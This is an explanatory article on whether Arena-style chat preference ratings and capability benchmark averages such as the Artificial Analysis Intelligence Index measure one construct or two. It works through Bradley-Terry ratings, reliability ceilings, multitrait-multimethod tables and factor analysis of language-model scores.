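# Do Chat Preference Scores and Capability Benchmarks Measure the Same Thing?

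## What would it mean for two scores to measure the same thing?

Developers and buyers of large language models compare them mainly by two kinds of score. A preference score comes from pairwise choices, in which a person or another language model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A capability score comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Both kinds of score produce a ranked list, and readers tend to treat either list as a ranking of how good the models are. Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and developed methods for deciding whether two tests measure the same quality. Researchers now apply those methods to language models.

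The lists sometimes disagree. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where members of the public vote on models' answers. It had a rating of 1,527, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests. Five days earlier, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) had put Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Gemini 4 Carbon behind both with 60 points. Another pair is further apart on the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. On Arena, Argon has the higher rating, 1,520 to 1,507.

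Do votes and test results reflect one underlying quality, or more than one? If they reflect only one, the reversals above are noise, and a company can use whichever score is cheaper. Otherwise, a developer can move up the preference leaderboard without making its model right more often, and may mistake the higher rank for an improvement in accuracy.

### From votes to ratings

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for the model that seems better, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. In November 2026, Arena reported over 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

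Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one absolute standard, while almost anyone can say which of two answers they like more. Voters get no grading rubric that defines "better," and the site counts a vote based on checking the arithmetic the same as one based on a friendlier tone.

Raw win rates would be a poor basis for a ranking, since a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. The usual remedy is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

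P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the two models are equally strong, A wins with probability one half, and that probability approaches 1 as A's lead in strength grows. Only the difference between strengths matters, so a statistician can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. The difference a − b equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes. The odds are 3 to 1, so with b fixed at 0, a = ln 3, or about 1.10. If a third model, C, beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and c is about 0.41. The difference between a and c is about 0.69, which is ln 2, so the formula predicts that A would win two out of three votes against C, even before anyone has compared them. If people then compare A with C and A wins only half the time, no set of three strengths fits every result exactly. The software calculates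 the strengths that make all the votes together most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote to offset how often the site draws that pair, because the site deliberately shows closely matched models more often.

Arena publishes its ratings on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead conventionally means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If Arena follows that convention, Gemini 4 Carbon's 25-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 means that voters would choose Carbon about 54 times in 100. The top fifteen models span 34 points, so the difference between first and eighth place is modest.

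Bradley and Terry's model gives each competitor one number, so it produces a single ranking however many qualities voters care about. The ranking is therefore no evidence that they care about only one. If voters prefer A for programming and B for condolence letters, the model blends the two preferences according to how many prompts of each kind voters sent. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can represent that cycle, so it is lost from the ranking. Chiang and colleagues point out that the margins of error can remain valid in large samples even where the model's assumptions fail, but this concerns the precision of the ratings rather than what they measure.

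### From test items to an average

A benchmark score is based on items, such as physics problems or faulty programs to repair. The grader marks each attempt right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of attempts marked right. Artificial Analysis generally counts only a model's first answer to an item and repeats some tests to reduce chance variation. One of its physics tests has 40 problems, and each model attempts every problem five times. A model that gets 50 of those 200 attempts right scores 25%.

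The company then combines the nine tests into a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. A model with category scores of 70, 60, 40 and 30 gets a total of 50, and so does a model that scores 50 in all four. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests and led the index, while other models did better in coding and knowledge work. If the company had given coding half the weight, another model might well have come first. Capability batteries and preference leaderboards both yield one number because somebody chose a calculation that produces one.

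The two kinds of score also overlap. A test called AA-Briefcase, in which models complete long office projects, makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis grades it partly against pass-or-fail criteria and partly by having language models compare two submissions and choose the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation. It then converts the results into an Elo rating, which it rescales and includes in the index's average. A small part of this capability score is therefore a preference score. If anything, this should pull the index towards agreement with Arena, which makes the reversals a little more interesting.

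False reversals can also appear when a model's votes and test results come from different settings. Many current models let the user choose how much effort they spend on reasoning before they answer, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists scores for that model ranging from 43 points at low effort to 57 at maximum. This does not explain Claude Fable 5.2's eighth place, since Arena ran it at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 is a less clear case, because Arena lists it at high effort, while its 58 points came at maximum. But GPT-6 Astra loses only two points between those settings, so effort alone probably doesn't explain an eight-point lead.

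### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so they infer these traits from answers to a questionnaire. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), called such an inferred attribute a "construct" and asked what would justify the inference. They argued that a construct is justified through a network of predictions. For example, a theory of anxiety implies that anxiety scores should rise before an examination, agree with clinicians' judgement, and have little to do with vocabulary. An investigator tests as many of these predictions as possible, and no single correlation is decisive. Bean, Kearns and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), apply the idea to language models. They say a benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about the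 quality it is supposed to measure.

A score is reliable if it comes out nearly the same when someone repeats the measurement with new questions of the same kind or a new sample of voters. A reliable score can still be useless for its purpose. For example, counting the words in an answer gives the same number every time, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

Reliability also limits how closely two scores can agree. On the standard assumption that their errors are independent,

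observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

A correlation between two scores is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling set by their reliabilities. If a benchmark average has a reliability of 0.95 and a preference rating has a reliability of 0.80, their correlation across models would be about 0.87 even if both measured exactly the same construct. An observed correlation of 0.87 would then mean perfect agreement apart from measurement noise, and an observed 0.60 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.69.

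Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a further requirement in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). The second requirement is easy to neglect. If a new creativity test correlates at 0.8 with an old one, but both also correlate at 0.8 with general intelligence, they may be measuring intelligence rather than creativity.

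Campbell and Fiske also saw that scores on two tests can correlate just because the tests share a format. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" will do so on questionnaires about both anxiety and optimism, which makes the two sets of scores correlate a little. To detect this method effect, an investigator measures at least two constructs by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

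For language models, the constructs might be correctness and a helpful manner. One method could score answers against a fixed standard, such as an answer key for correctness and a checklist for manner. The other could have judges compare pairs of answers, picking the more correct one in one round and the better expressed one in another. The numbers here are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

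| | Correctness, fixed standard | Manner, fixed standard | Correctness, pairwise | Manner, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, fixed standard | (0.95) | | | |
| Manner, fixed standard | 0.40 | (0.90) | | |
| Correctness, pairwise | 0.75 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Manner, pairwise | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 | (0.90) |

The convergent correlations are 0.75 for correctness and 0.70 for manner. Both exceed every correlation between correctness and manner, so these imaginary measures pass Campbell and Fiske's main tests. They also show a method effect, because correctness and manner correlate at only 0.25 when the methods differ but at 0.55 when judges make pairwise choices about both. Perhaps a judge who enjoys an answer's tone is also more likely to judge it correct.

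Comparing Arena with the Intelligence Index fills one cell of such a table, but it is unclear which one, because the method changes from votes to answer keys and the construct may change too. Voters receive no instructions, so they could be judging correctness, manner or some mixture. A middling correlation might mean that voters care about something other than correctness, or equally that they care about correctness but judge it badly. It might also mean that long and neatly formatted answers sway them, an effect statisticians can partly adjust for. Telling these explanations apart requires the other cells.

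### Three explanations for a correlation

The two kinds of score will certainly correlate across a wide enough range of models. Arena's list still includes LLaMA 13B, a model from 2023 that would rank far below Gemini 4 Carbon on any sensible measure. The questions are why the scores correlate and how much of the correlation remains among models that are closer in ability.

Votes and test results may both measure one construct, a single general quality, each with its own errors. If so, the correlation between them should be as high as their reliability allows. Reversals like that of Carbon and Fable 5.2 should be due to chance, so with new voters and new questions, the gap should change sign about as often as not. Any change in training that truly raised one score would also raise the other. A lasting gap would be evidence against this explanation, but not decisive evidence, because an effect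 of the measurement method can also last. For example, if voters favor long answers, a model that writes them will benefit in every round of voting.

The two scores may measure different but correlated qualities. Voters may reward a quality that overlaps with capability, for instance because they notice and penalize some wrong answers. The correlation should then be substantial at every model size but remain below the ceiling, and gaps between the scores should persist and follow a pattern. There is some sign of a pattern at the company level. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the Intelligence Index, but in late November, Arena's top fifteen models all came from Google, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's absence is hard to attribute to chance, though Arena may not have rated its latest models. Retraining a model to be more accurate should also gain it some votes, while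 making it more pleasant could gain votes without improving its benchmark scores.

The two constructs may rise together only because a third variable raises both. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have larger feet and know more words. The correlation almost disappears among children of the same age. Model size could be a similar shared cause. Larger models, trained on more data, may answer more test items correctly and also write more fluently, without either ability contributing to the other.

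This last explanation makes the sharpest prediction, which an investigator can check with a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two scores once a third variable is held fixed. For scores x and y and size z, it is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If model size correlates at 0.9 with benchmark accuracy and at 0.8 with preference ratings, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.72 between the two scores. Even a strong observed correlation of 0.72 would then leave a partial correlation of zero after controlling for size.

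Model size is a plausible common cause of both scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed benchmark results from a public leaderboard and argued that standard statistical models used to extract a general capability from such results often recover little more than each language model's number of parameters. The study covers only benchmarks, so it cannot show that size also drives votes, but it does show how easily an investigator could mistake a measure of size for a measure of ability.

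Holding size fixed is difficult in practice, partly because some developers, including OpenAI, do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. The result is also hard to interpret. If size makes models more accurate and voters reward accuracy, then size affects votes through capability, and adjusting for size removes part of the connection the investigator wants to find. A partial correlation near zero fits this explanation about as well as it fits two unrelated abilities that both improve with size. Comparisons across existing models cannot fully separate these explanations, however many models they include. Changing one model's training while keeping its size fixed, and measuring both scores before and after, has a much better chance of separating them. Factor models, which explain a table of correlations by a few unobserved variables, can help with the separate question of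 how many constructs are needed to account for the scores.

### Why preference scores came to be called "alignment"

In AI safety, an aligned system is one that pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The word also came to be used for preference scores. Developers turned raw text predictors into assistants by training them on people's choices between answers, and described the aim as aligning models with human preferences. A leaderboard built from the same kind of choice then looked like the natural way to measure success. Chiang and colleagues present Chatbot Arena this way, arguing that conventional benchmarks fail to assess a model's "alignment with human preferences" in open-ended tasks. When that phrase is shortened to "alignment", a vote for the answer somebody liked can be mistaken for a measurement of alignment in the safety sense.

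The full phrase is accurate enough, but the short one implies far more. A voter who reads two answers to an everyday question learns almost nothing about how either model would behave with access to a company's servers. Arena now describes its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at "everyday chat" and lists an Alignment Index separately.

The term "alignment tax" comes from the same vocabulary and means capability that a model loses because its developer trained it to be helpful, honest or harmless. The term makes sense only if alignment and capability are distinct and researchers can measure them separately. If preference scores and benchmarks measured the same thing, a case where one rose while the other fell could only result from error or the effect of the measurement method.

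Benchmark authors have often been vague about what their scores measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often targeted qualities such as "harmlessness", whose meaning researchers disagree about. Just 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of another benchmark for a similar quality, the minimum needed to claim convergent validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well.

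## How does factor analysis test for one construct or two?

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single unobserved variable, general intelligence, raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. Researchers who apply the method to AI treat language models as the test-takers and benchmarks or preference ratings as the tests. They look for the fewest unobserved variables, or latent factors, that would reproduce the correlations among the scores. If one factor could reproduce every correlation, researchers would have no reason from these scores to think that preference ratings and benchmarks measure two constructs.

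### The common factor model

Suppose that there is only one factor, and rescale every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the language models. The common factor model splits each score into two parts:

score = loading × factor + unique part

Each language model has one value on the factor, which stays the same from test to test. Each test has a loading, the strength of the relation between its scores and the factor. The unique part contains everything else that affects a language model's score on that test, such as an unfamiliar answer format or plain luck. The factor model assumes that the unique parts of different tests are unrelated to each other and to the factor. Two tests can then correlate only through the factor, so

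correlation between two tests = loading of one test × loading of the other

The square of a test's loading is its communality, the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. The remainder is its uniqueness. A test with a loading of 0.9 has a communality of 0.81 and a uniqueness of 0.19.

With several factors, each score is a sum of loadings times factors, plus the unique part. The correlations then follow the matrix equation

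R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Here R contains the correlations among the tests, and Λ contains the loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Φ contains the correlations among the factors, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the uniquenesses. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied a version with uncorrelated factors to 60 language models and 44 benchmarks. In that version, Φ drops out of the equation, and a test's communality is the sum of its squared loadings.

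Factor analysis resembles partial correlation, except that the analyst holds an unobserved variable fixed. If one factor is enough to explain the correlations between tests, test scores should be uncorrelated among language models with the same value on that factor.

Many studies of benchmarks instead use principal component analysis, which often gives similar numbers. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, weighted to vary as much as possible across language models. Kearns points out that this amounts to a factor model with the unique parts set to zero. If an awkward prompt lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, factor analysis can assign the effect to that benchmark's unique part, whereas in principal component analysis some of it ends up in the component. Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis because a single erratic benchmark can dominate a principal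 component.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates a loading for every test on every factor, and the investigator interprets the pattern afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the investigator decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero and checks whether the model fits the correlations. This is a stricter test of a claim such as "votes and benchmarks measure different things", but it can fail to produce a valid solution. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) planned a confirmatory model with four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. The software returned negative variances, which are impossible, so they explored the data and settled on a different structure. A model revised in this way fits partly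 because the investigators fitted it to those data, so they need to test it on a new sample before treating it as confirmed.

### One factor or two: a worked example

In a hypothetical example, each of a large set of language models has four scores. Two are benchmark scores, in mathematics and coding, and two are preference scores, from public votes and an LLM judge. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.81, as do the two preference scores. Each benchmark correlates with each preference score at 0.63.

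These are all high correlations, and it would be easy to conclude that the four scores measure one thing. But a single factor would impose a strict condition on them. Each correlation would be a product of two loadings, so multiplying the correlation within the benchmarks by the correlation within the preference scores would give the product of all four loadings. Multiplying mathematics-with-votes by coding-with-judge would give the same four loadings in a different order. The two products should therefore be equal:

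0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66, but 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40

They are far apart, so no single factor can produce these correlations. The single factor that fits best by least squares has a loading of 0.83 on every score and predicts a correlation of 0.69 for every pair. That is 0.12 too low for pairs of scores of the same kind and 0.06 too high for other pairs.

Now allow two factors, capability for the benchmarks and preference for the other two scores, and give every score a loading of 0.9 on its own factor. Scores of the same kind should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as they do. The correlation between a benchmark and a preference score also depends on the correlation between the factors:

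0.9 × 0.9 × factor correlation = 0.63, so factor correlation = 0.78

The two-factor model reproduces all six correlations exactly. It uses five estimates (four loadings and the correlation between the factors), so the data could have contradicted it in only one way. Real data would never fit perfectly, because correlations from a finite sample of language models always contain some chance variation.

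A factor correlation of 0.78 means the two factors share about 60% of their variance. So the two constructs in the example overlap heavily, and the benchmarks would predict a language model's popularity fairly well even though they measure something different.

### Correcting for measurement error

No benchmark in the example correlates with a preference score at more than 0.63, yet the factors correlate at 0.78. The observed correlations are lower because each score's unique part adds variation that the other scores don't share. The analyst can correct for this by reversing the earlier reliability formula, dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling that the two reliabilities set. If the unique parts are pure noise, each score has a reliability of 0.81, so the ceiling is also 0.81, and 0.63 / 0.81 gives 0.78 again. Averaging scores also reduces this effect, because errors partly cancel.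 The mean of the two benchmarks would correlate with the mean of the two preference scores at 0.70, and with ten scores of each kind the correlation would be 0.76.

Correcting for unreliability can change a comparison between correlations considerably. Ilić and Gignac give reliabilities for 12 tests across 591 language models. Two short mathematics tests, with 51 and 29 questions, have reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.72 and correlate at 0.56. Two longer tests, HellaSwag (commonsense sentence completion) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), each have a reliability of 0.99 and correlate at 0.58. The correction raises the first correlation to 0.77 but the second only to 0.59. The median reliability of the 12 tests is 0.97, so random error lowers most of the correlations among them only slightly.

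Correcting for reliability removes only random error. The factor model also removes whatever is specific to one test, even if it recurs each time the test is repeated. If each score in the worked example had a reliability of 0.97, the reliability formula would raise the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.65, while the factor model would still give 0.78. The reliability correction is therefore appropriate for comparing two particular leaderboards, and the factor correlation for comparing the constructs behind them. Arena has millions of votes, so its ratings probably contain little random error across its full range of models, and correcting for that error is unlikely to close much of a gap between Arena and the benchmarks.

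### Why one preference score is not enough

Researchers often have only one preference score, typically Arena's rating, to compare with many benchmarks. If the example had no LLM judge, public votes would still correlate at 0.63 with each benchmark, and the benchmarks would still have loadings of 0.9 on capability. The votes' loading on a preference factor, multiplied by the correlation between the two factors, would therefore have to be 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.70. The data would determine this product, but not the loading or the correlation separately.

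Votes could be a perfect measure (a loading of 1) of a construct that correlates at 0.70 with capability, a rough measure (a loading of 0.70) of capability itself, or anything in between. All of these fit the data equally well. Adding a hundred benchmarks would make the capability factor more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. An exploratory analysis would assign 49% of the variance in votes to the general factor and 51% to uniqueness, without distinguishing a real second construct from the quirks of one website's visitors. Good evidence that the votes are reliable would rule out chance as the explanation, but the visitors' quirks would remain a possible one.

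The LLM judge's scores correlate with the votes at 0.81. If the two shared only capability, each with a loading of 0.70, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. They therefore share something else, but it need not be a second construct. A model with a single factor, with loadings of 0.9 for the benchmarks and 0.7 for the preference scores, also reproduces all six correlations exactly if the unique parts of the two preference scores have a covariance of 0.32. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) shows a similar pair of diagrams, one with a single latent variable and the other with two. Both imply the same correlations, so a good fit cannot decide between them.

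Voters and the LLM judge may both respond to a second quality, or they may both judge capability and share a bias toward long answers. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator needs several preference measures that work in different ways, such as pairwise votes, ratings of single answers on a fixed scale, and records of which model people keep using. Three measures are also safer than two, because if the preference factor were uncorrelated with capability, two preference scores would provide only one correlation from which to estimate two loadings.

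### How many factors to keep

The worked example was small enough to solve by hand, but with a dozen or more benchmarks, analysts usually begin with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component accounts for, measured in units of one test's variance, so the eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4. A common rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, is to keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1.

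The eigenvalues in the example are 3.07, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.19, so Kaiser's rule gives one factor, although the correlations came from two. With these loadings, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the factors correlate below 0.5. Capability and preference very likely correlate more strongly than that, so finding one factor from a few scores of each kind is weak evidence that they are the same construct. The rule is more sensitive with more scores. With five benchmarks and five preference scores, and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue would be 1.09.

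Parallel analysis, which John Horn published in 1965, accounts for the fact that even random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1. The analyst generates many sets of random data with the same numbers of tests and language models, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the corresponding random eigenvalues, often their 95th percentile. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a language model at a particular effort setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. The 1.09 from the larger invented example would fall below thresholds like these.

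A dominant first factor doesn't always rule out others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance, but also finds up to three components above the random threshold. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. They describe eight as a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation.

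Fit indices compare the correlations that a factor model predicts with those in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) are near 1 for a good model, and analysts often require at least 0.95. Fit indices can disagree with parallel analysis. Parallel analysis suggested one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model had a TLI of just 0.814, and two factors raised it only to 0.870. They note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. An extra factor almost always brings the predictions closer to the data, so analysts can't settle the number by adding factors until the fit looks good. Information criteria, which Kearns used, offset this by penalizing each additional parameter the model estimates.

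Prediction can also test whether extra factors are useful. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a three-factor summary accounted for 81% of the variance and a plain average for 77%. This small advantage appeared with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had found a single factor in the same data, so there can be useful structure beyond the first factor that is too weak to pass the random threshold.

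For votes and benchmarks, counting eigenvalues seems to me a poor way to settle the question, and a confirmatory comparison is better.

An investigator can fit a model with two factors and estimate the correlation between them. A correlation of exactly 1 would mean that the two factors are the same, so the investigator checks whether the estimate's margin of error includes 1.

### Why the names are partly a choice

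Even after analysts choose the number of factors, different sets of loadings can produce the same correlations. Analysts can rotate the factors like the axes of a map, which changes the coordinates of places but not the distances between them. Each row below reproduces the correlations in the worked example equally well, apart from rounding.

| Solution | Benchmarks' loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Preference scores' loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Correlation between factors |
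|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors | 0.90 and 0 | 0 and 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Uncorrelated factors | 0.81 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.81 | 0 |
| General factor and contrast | 0.85 and 0.30 | 0.85 and −0.30 | 0 |

An analyst who prefers the correlated factors would call them "capability" and "preference" and report two overlapping constructs. Another who prefers the general factor and contrast could report one dominant quality, which explains 72% of the variance, and a minor tendency to do better on tests than with voters, which explains 9%. The analysts would appear to disagree, but they would be describing the same data. Analysts usually choose a rotation that gives each test a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others. This makes the factors easier to name, but the choice reflects a preference for tidy descriptions rather than a finding about language models.

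Naming the factors also requires judgement. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose labels from summaries of the tests with the highest loadings. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, falls under "long-document comprehension", and a mathematics test and a test of summaries both fall under "precision and fidelity". As Maimon and colleagues stress, the labels don't affect the loadings, but a reader who sees only the labels may mistake them for the result.

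### Few models, and related ones

All these methods start from correlations, which are imprecise when estimated from few language models. With 30 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.63 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.81, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.81 that revealed two factors in the example could be due to chance. With 300 models, the interval narrows to about 0.56 to 0.69. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats more than 100 models as a requirement for valid factor analysis. Kearns notes that an early study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had a CFI of only 0.70, which they attributed to the small sample.

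Extracting too many factors from a small sample also makes the loadings unstable. When Zhu extracted three factors from the 96 configurations, one benchmark's loading had an interval of 0.10 to 0.78, so the benchmark could be almost unrelated to the factor or strongly related to it.

A large sample of models may contain few independent cases, because developers often make new models by further training an existing one, and the new models inherit many of its strengths and weaknesses. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same Llama-7B architecture and traced them to six separately trained ancestors. An analyst who counts them as 21 independent cases will report margins of error that are too narrow. Also, if a third of the sample descends from one base model that is good at mathematics but dull in conversation, a factor may appear that mainly separates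 this family from the rest.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, partly by removing those with similar names and the same number of parameters. Their results barely changed between the larger and smaller samples. Zhu's results changed more when keeping one row per base model cut the sample from 96 rows to 89. The first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Another option is to keep related models and account for their similarity statistically, as *AI Cartography* (2026) does with separate terms for a model's architecture and its contributor.

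Even a sample of unrelated models is not a random draw from a stable population. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly as new models replace old ones. Factors found among 2024 models may therefore not reappear among 2026 models.

### Does a factor exist inside a model?

Even if a careful study finds separate capability and preference factors, it does not follow that each language model contains two corresponding parts. Borsboom and colleagues object to the same inference about people. A standard factor analysis compares many individuals at one time, so its factors describe how individuals differ and do not show how any of them produces an answer.

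They imagine Albert Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 in an intelligence test. He reads the numbers, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. A full account of how he found the answer would include perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence would not be one of the steps. They also cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues, in which a model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well even though each simulated person had a different factor structure.

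Studies of language models give some support to the analogy. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 language models and found that those with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compared internal measurements of eight open models. Two Llama models of different sizes had nearly identical scores on a test of following instructions, but the smaller one spread its internal activity over more dimensions. These results show that two models can reach similar scores in different ways, but they don't show that a general factor is meaningless.

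The correlations could arise without a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that psychologists usually attribute positive correlations between tests to some underlying attribute. On a rival account, abilities such as memory and language help each other develop, which makes the tests correlate even if there is no general ability. Something similar could happen in training if, for example, learning to code also improved a model's mathematics.

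In a 2015 reply to Borsboom and colleagues, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that if differences in a factor cause differences in scores, then changing the factor must change at least one individual's scores, because it would make no sense for a cause to act on a population but on none of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answered that a person's position on a factor is relative, like a place in a race. A cyclist who finished first could have come second because he rode more slowly or because somebody else rode faster. An intervention can likewise lower a person's position on a factor by changing everyone else.

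This answer keeps the purely comparative reading consistent, but Borsboom concedes that he finds that reading unsatisfying. People who study a drug's effect on depression want to know what happens to a patient, beyond any change in the patient's rank. Similarly, a factor analysis can show that language models with higher benchmark scores tend to win more votes, but a developer wants to know whether making one particular model more capable would win it more votes. Psychologists can rarely change a person's intelligence and test them again, whereas a developer can retrain a model and then measure its benchmark and preference scores.

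## How many abilities do capability benchmarks measure?

A language model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others, even when one tests law and another tests programming. In most factor studies, a single general capability factor accounts for about two thirds or more of the variation in scores. Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors there are, and about whether the general factor is an ability or just reflects how large and how recent the models are.

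Both disagreements affect any comparison with preference scores. If the benchmarks measure one ability, their average is a reasonable measure of capability, and a weak correlation with votes suggests that voters respond to something else. If they measure several abilities, votes could correlate strongly with one of them but only weakly with the average.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply factor analysis to language models. It analyzed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. The paper used a rule that balances fit against simplicity to arrive at three factors, which it named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Together they accounted for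 82% of the variance. The correlations between factors were only 0.22 to 0.51, so the paper concluded that capabilities "are not monolithic".

They also found an early hint that post-training can improve some abilities while weakening others. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modeling (−0.50), which reflects how well a model predicts the next words of ordinary text. The evidence is weak because there were so few models and the fit was so poor, and the fine-tuned models may have differed from the rest in other ways.

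Ilić and Gignac studied 591 language models. They had planned to model four abilities but had to abandon that, and settled on a general factor that loads on all 12 tests plus a smaller factor that combines reading, writing and knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the mean correlation between tests was 0.73. Among people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The language models in this sample were therefore more uniformly strong or weak across tests than people are.

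### The general factor in recent leaderboards

Two newer analyses also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu analyzed 12 benchmarks from the same company's July 2026 leaderboard. Their mean correlation was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Because the two studies share a data source and probably many models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

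Zhu mainly wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, which test professional work and the use of software tools, measure something that the other eight do not. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which suggests they don't, but three factors predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better than a plain average.

The two tests disagree because one is much stricter than the other. A second factor has to exceed the random threshold, which is high with only 96 rows of data. The prediction test only requires a dimension to make the errors a little smaller. The squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Zhu compared both predictions on the same models, which kept the interval around that estimate (0.019 to 0.055) narrow enough to exclude zero.

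With the same prediction method, the gain was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks, at 0.048, so it doesn't show that the economic benchmarks are special. Zhu also hid only one benchmark at a time, so the other three economic benchmarks could help predict the missing one. Because the gain also depended on the prediction method, the safest reading is that the 12 benchmarks contain at most a little more than one dimension.

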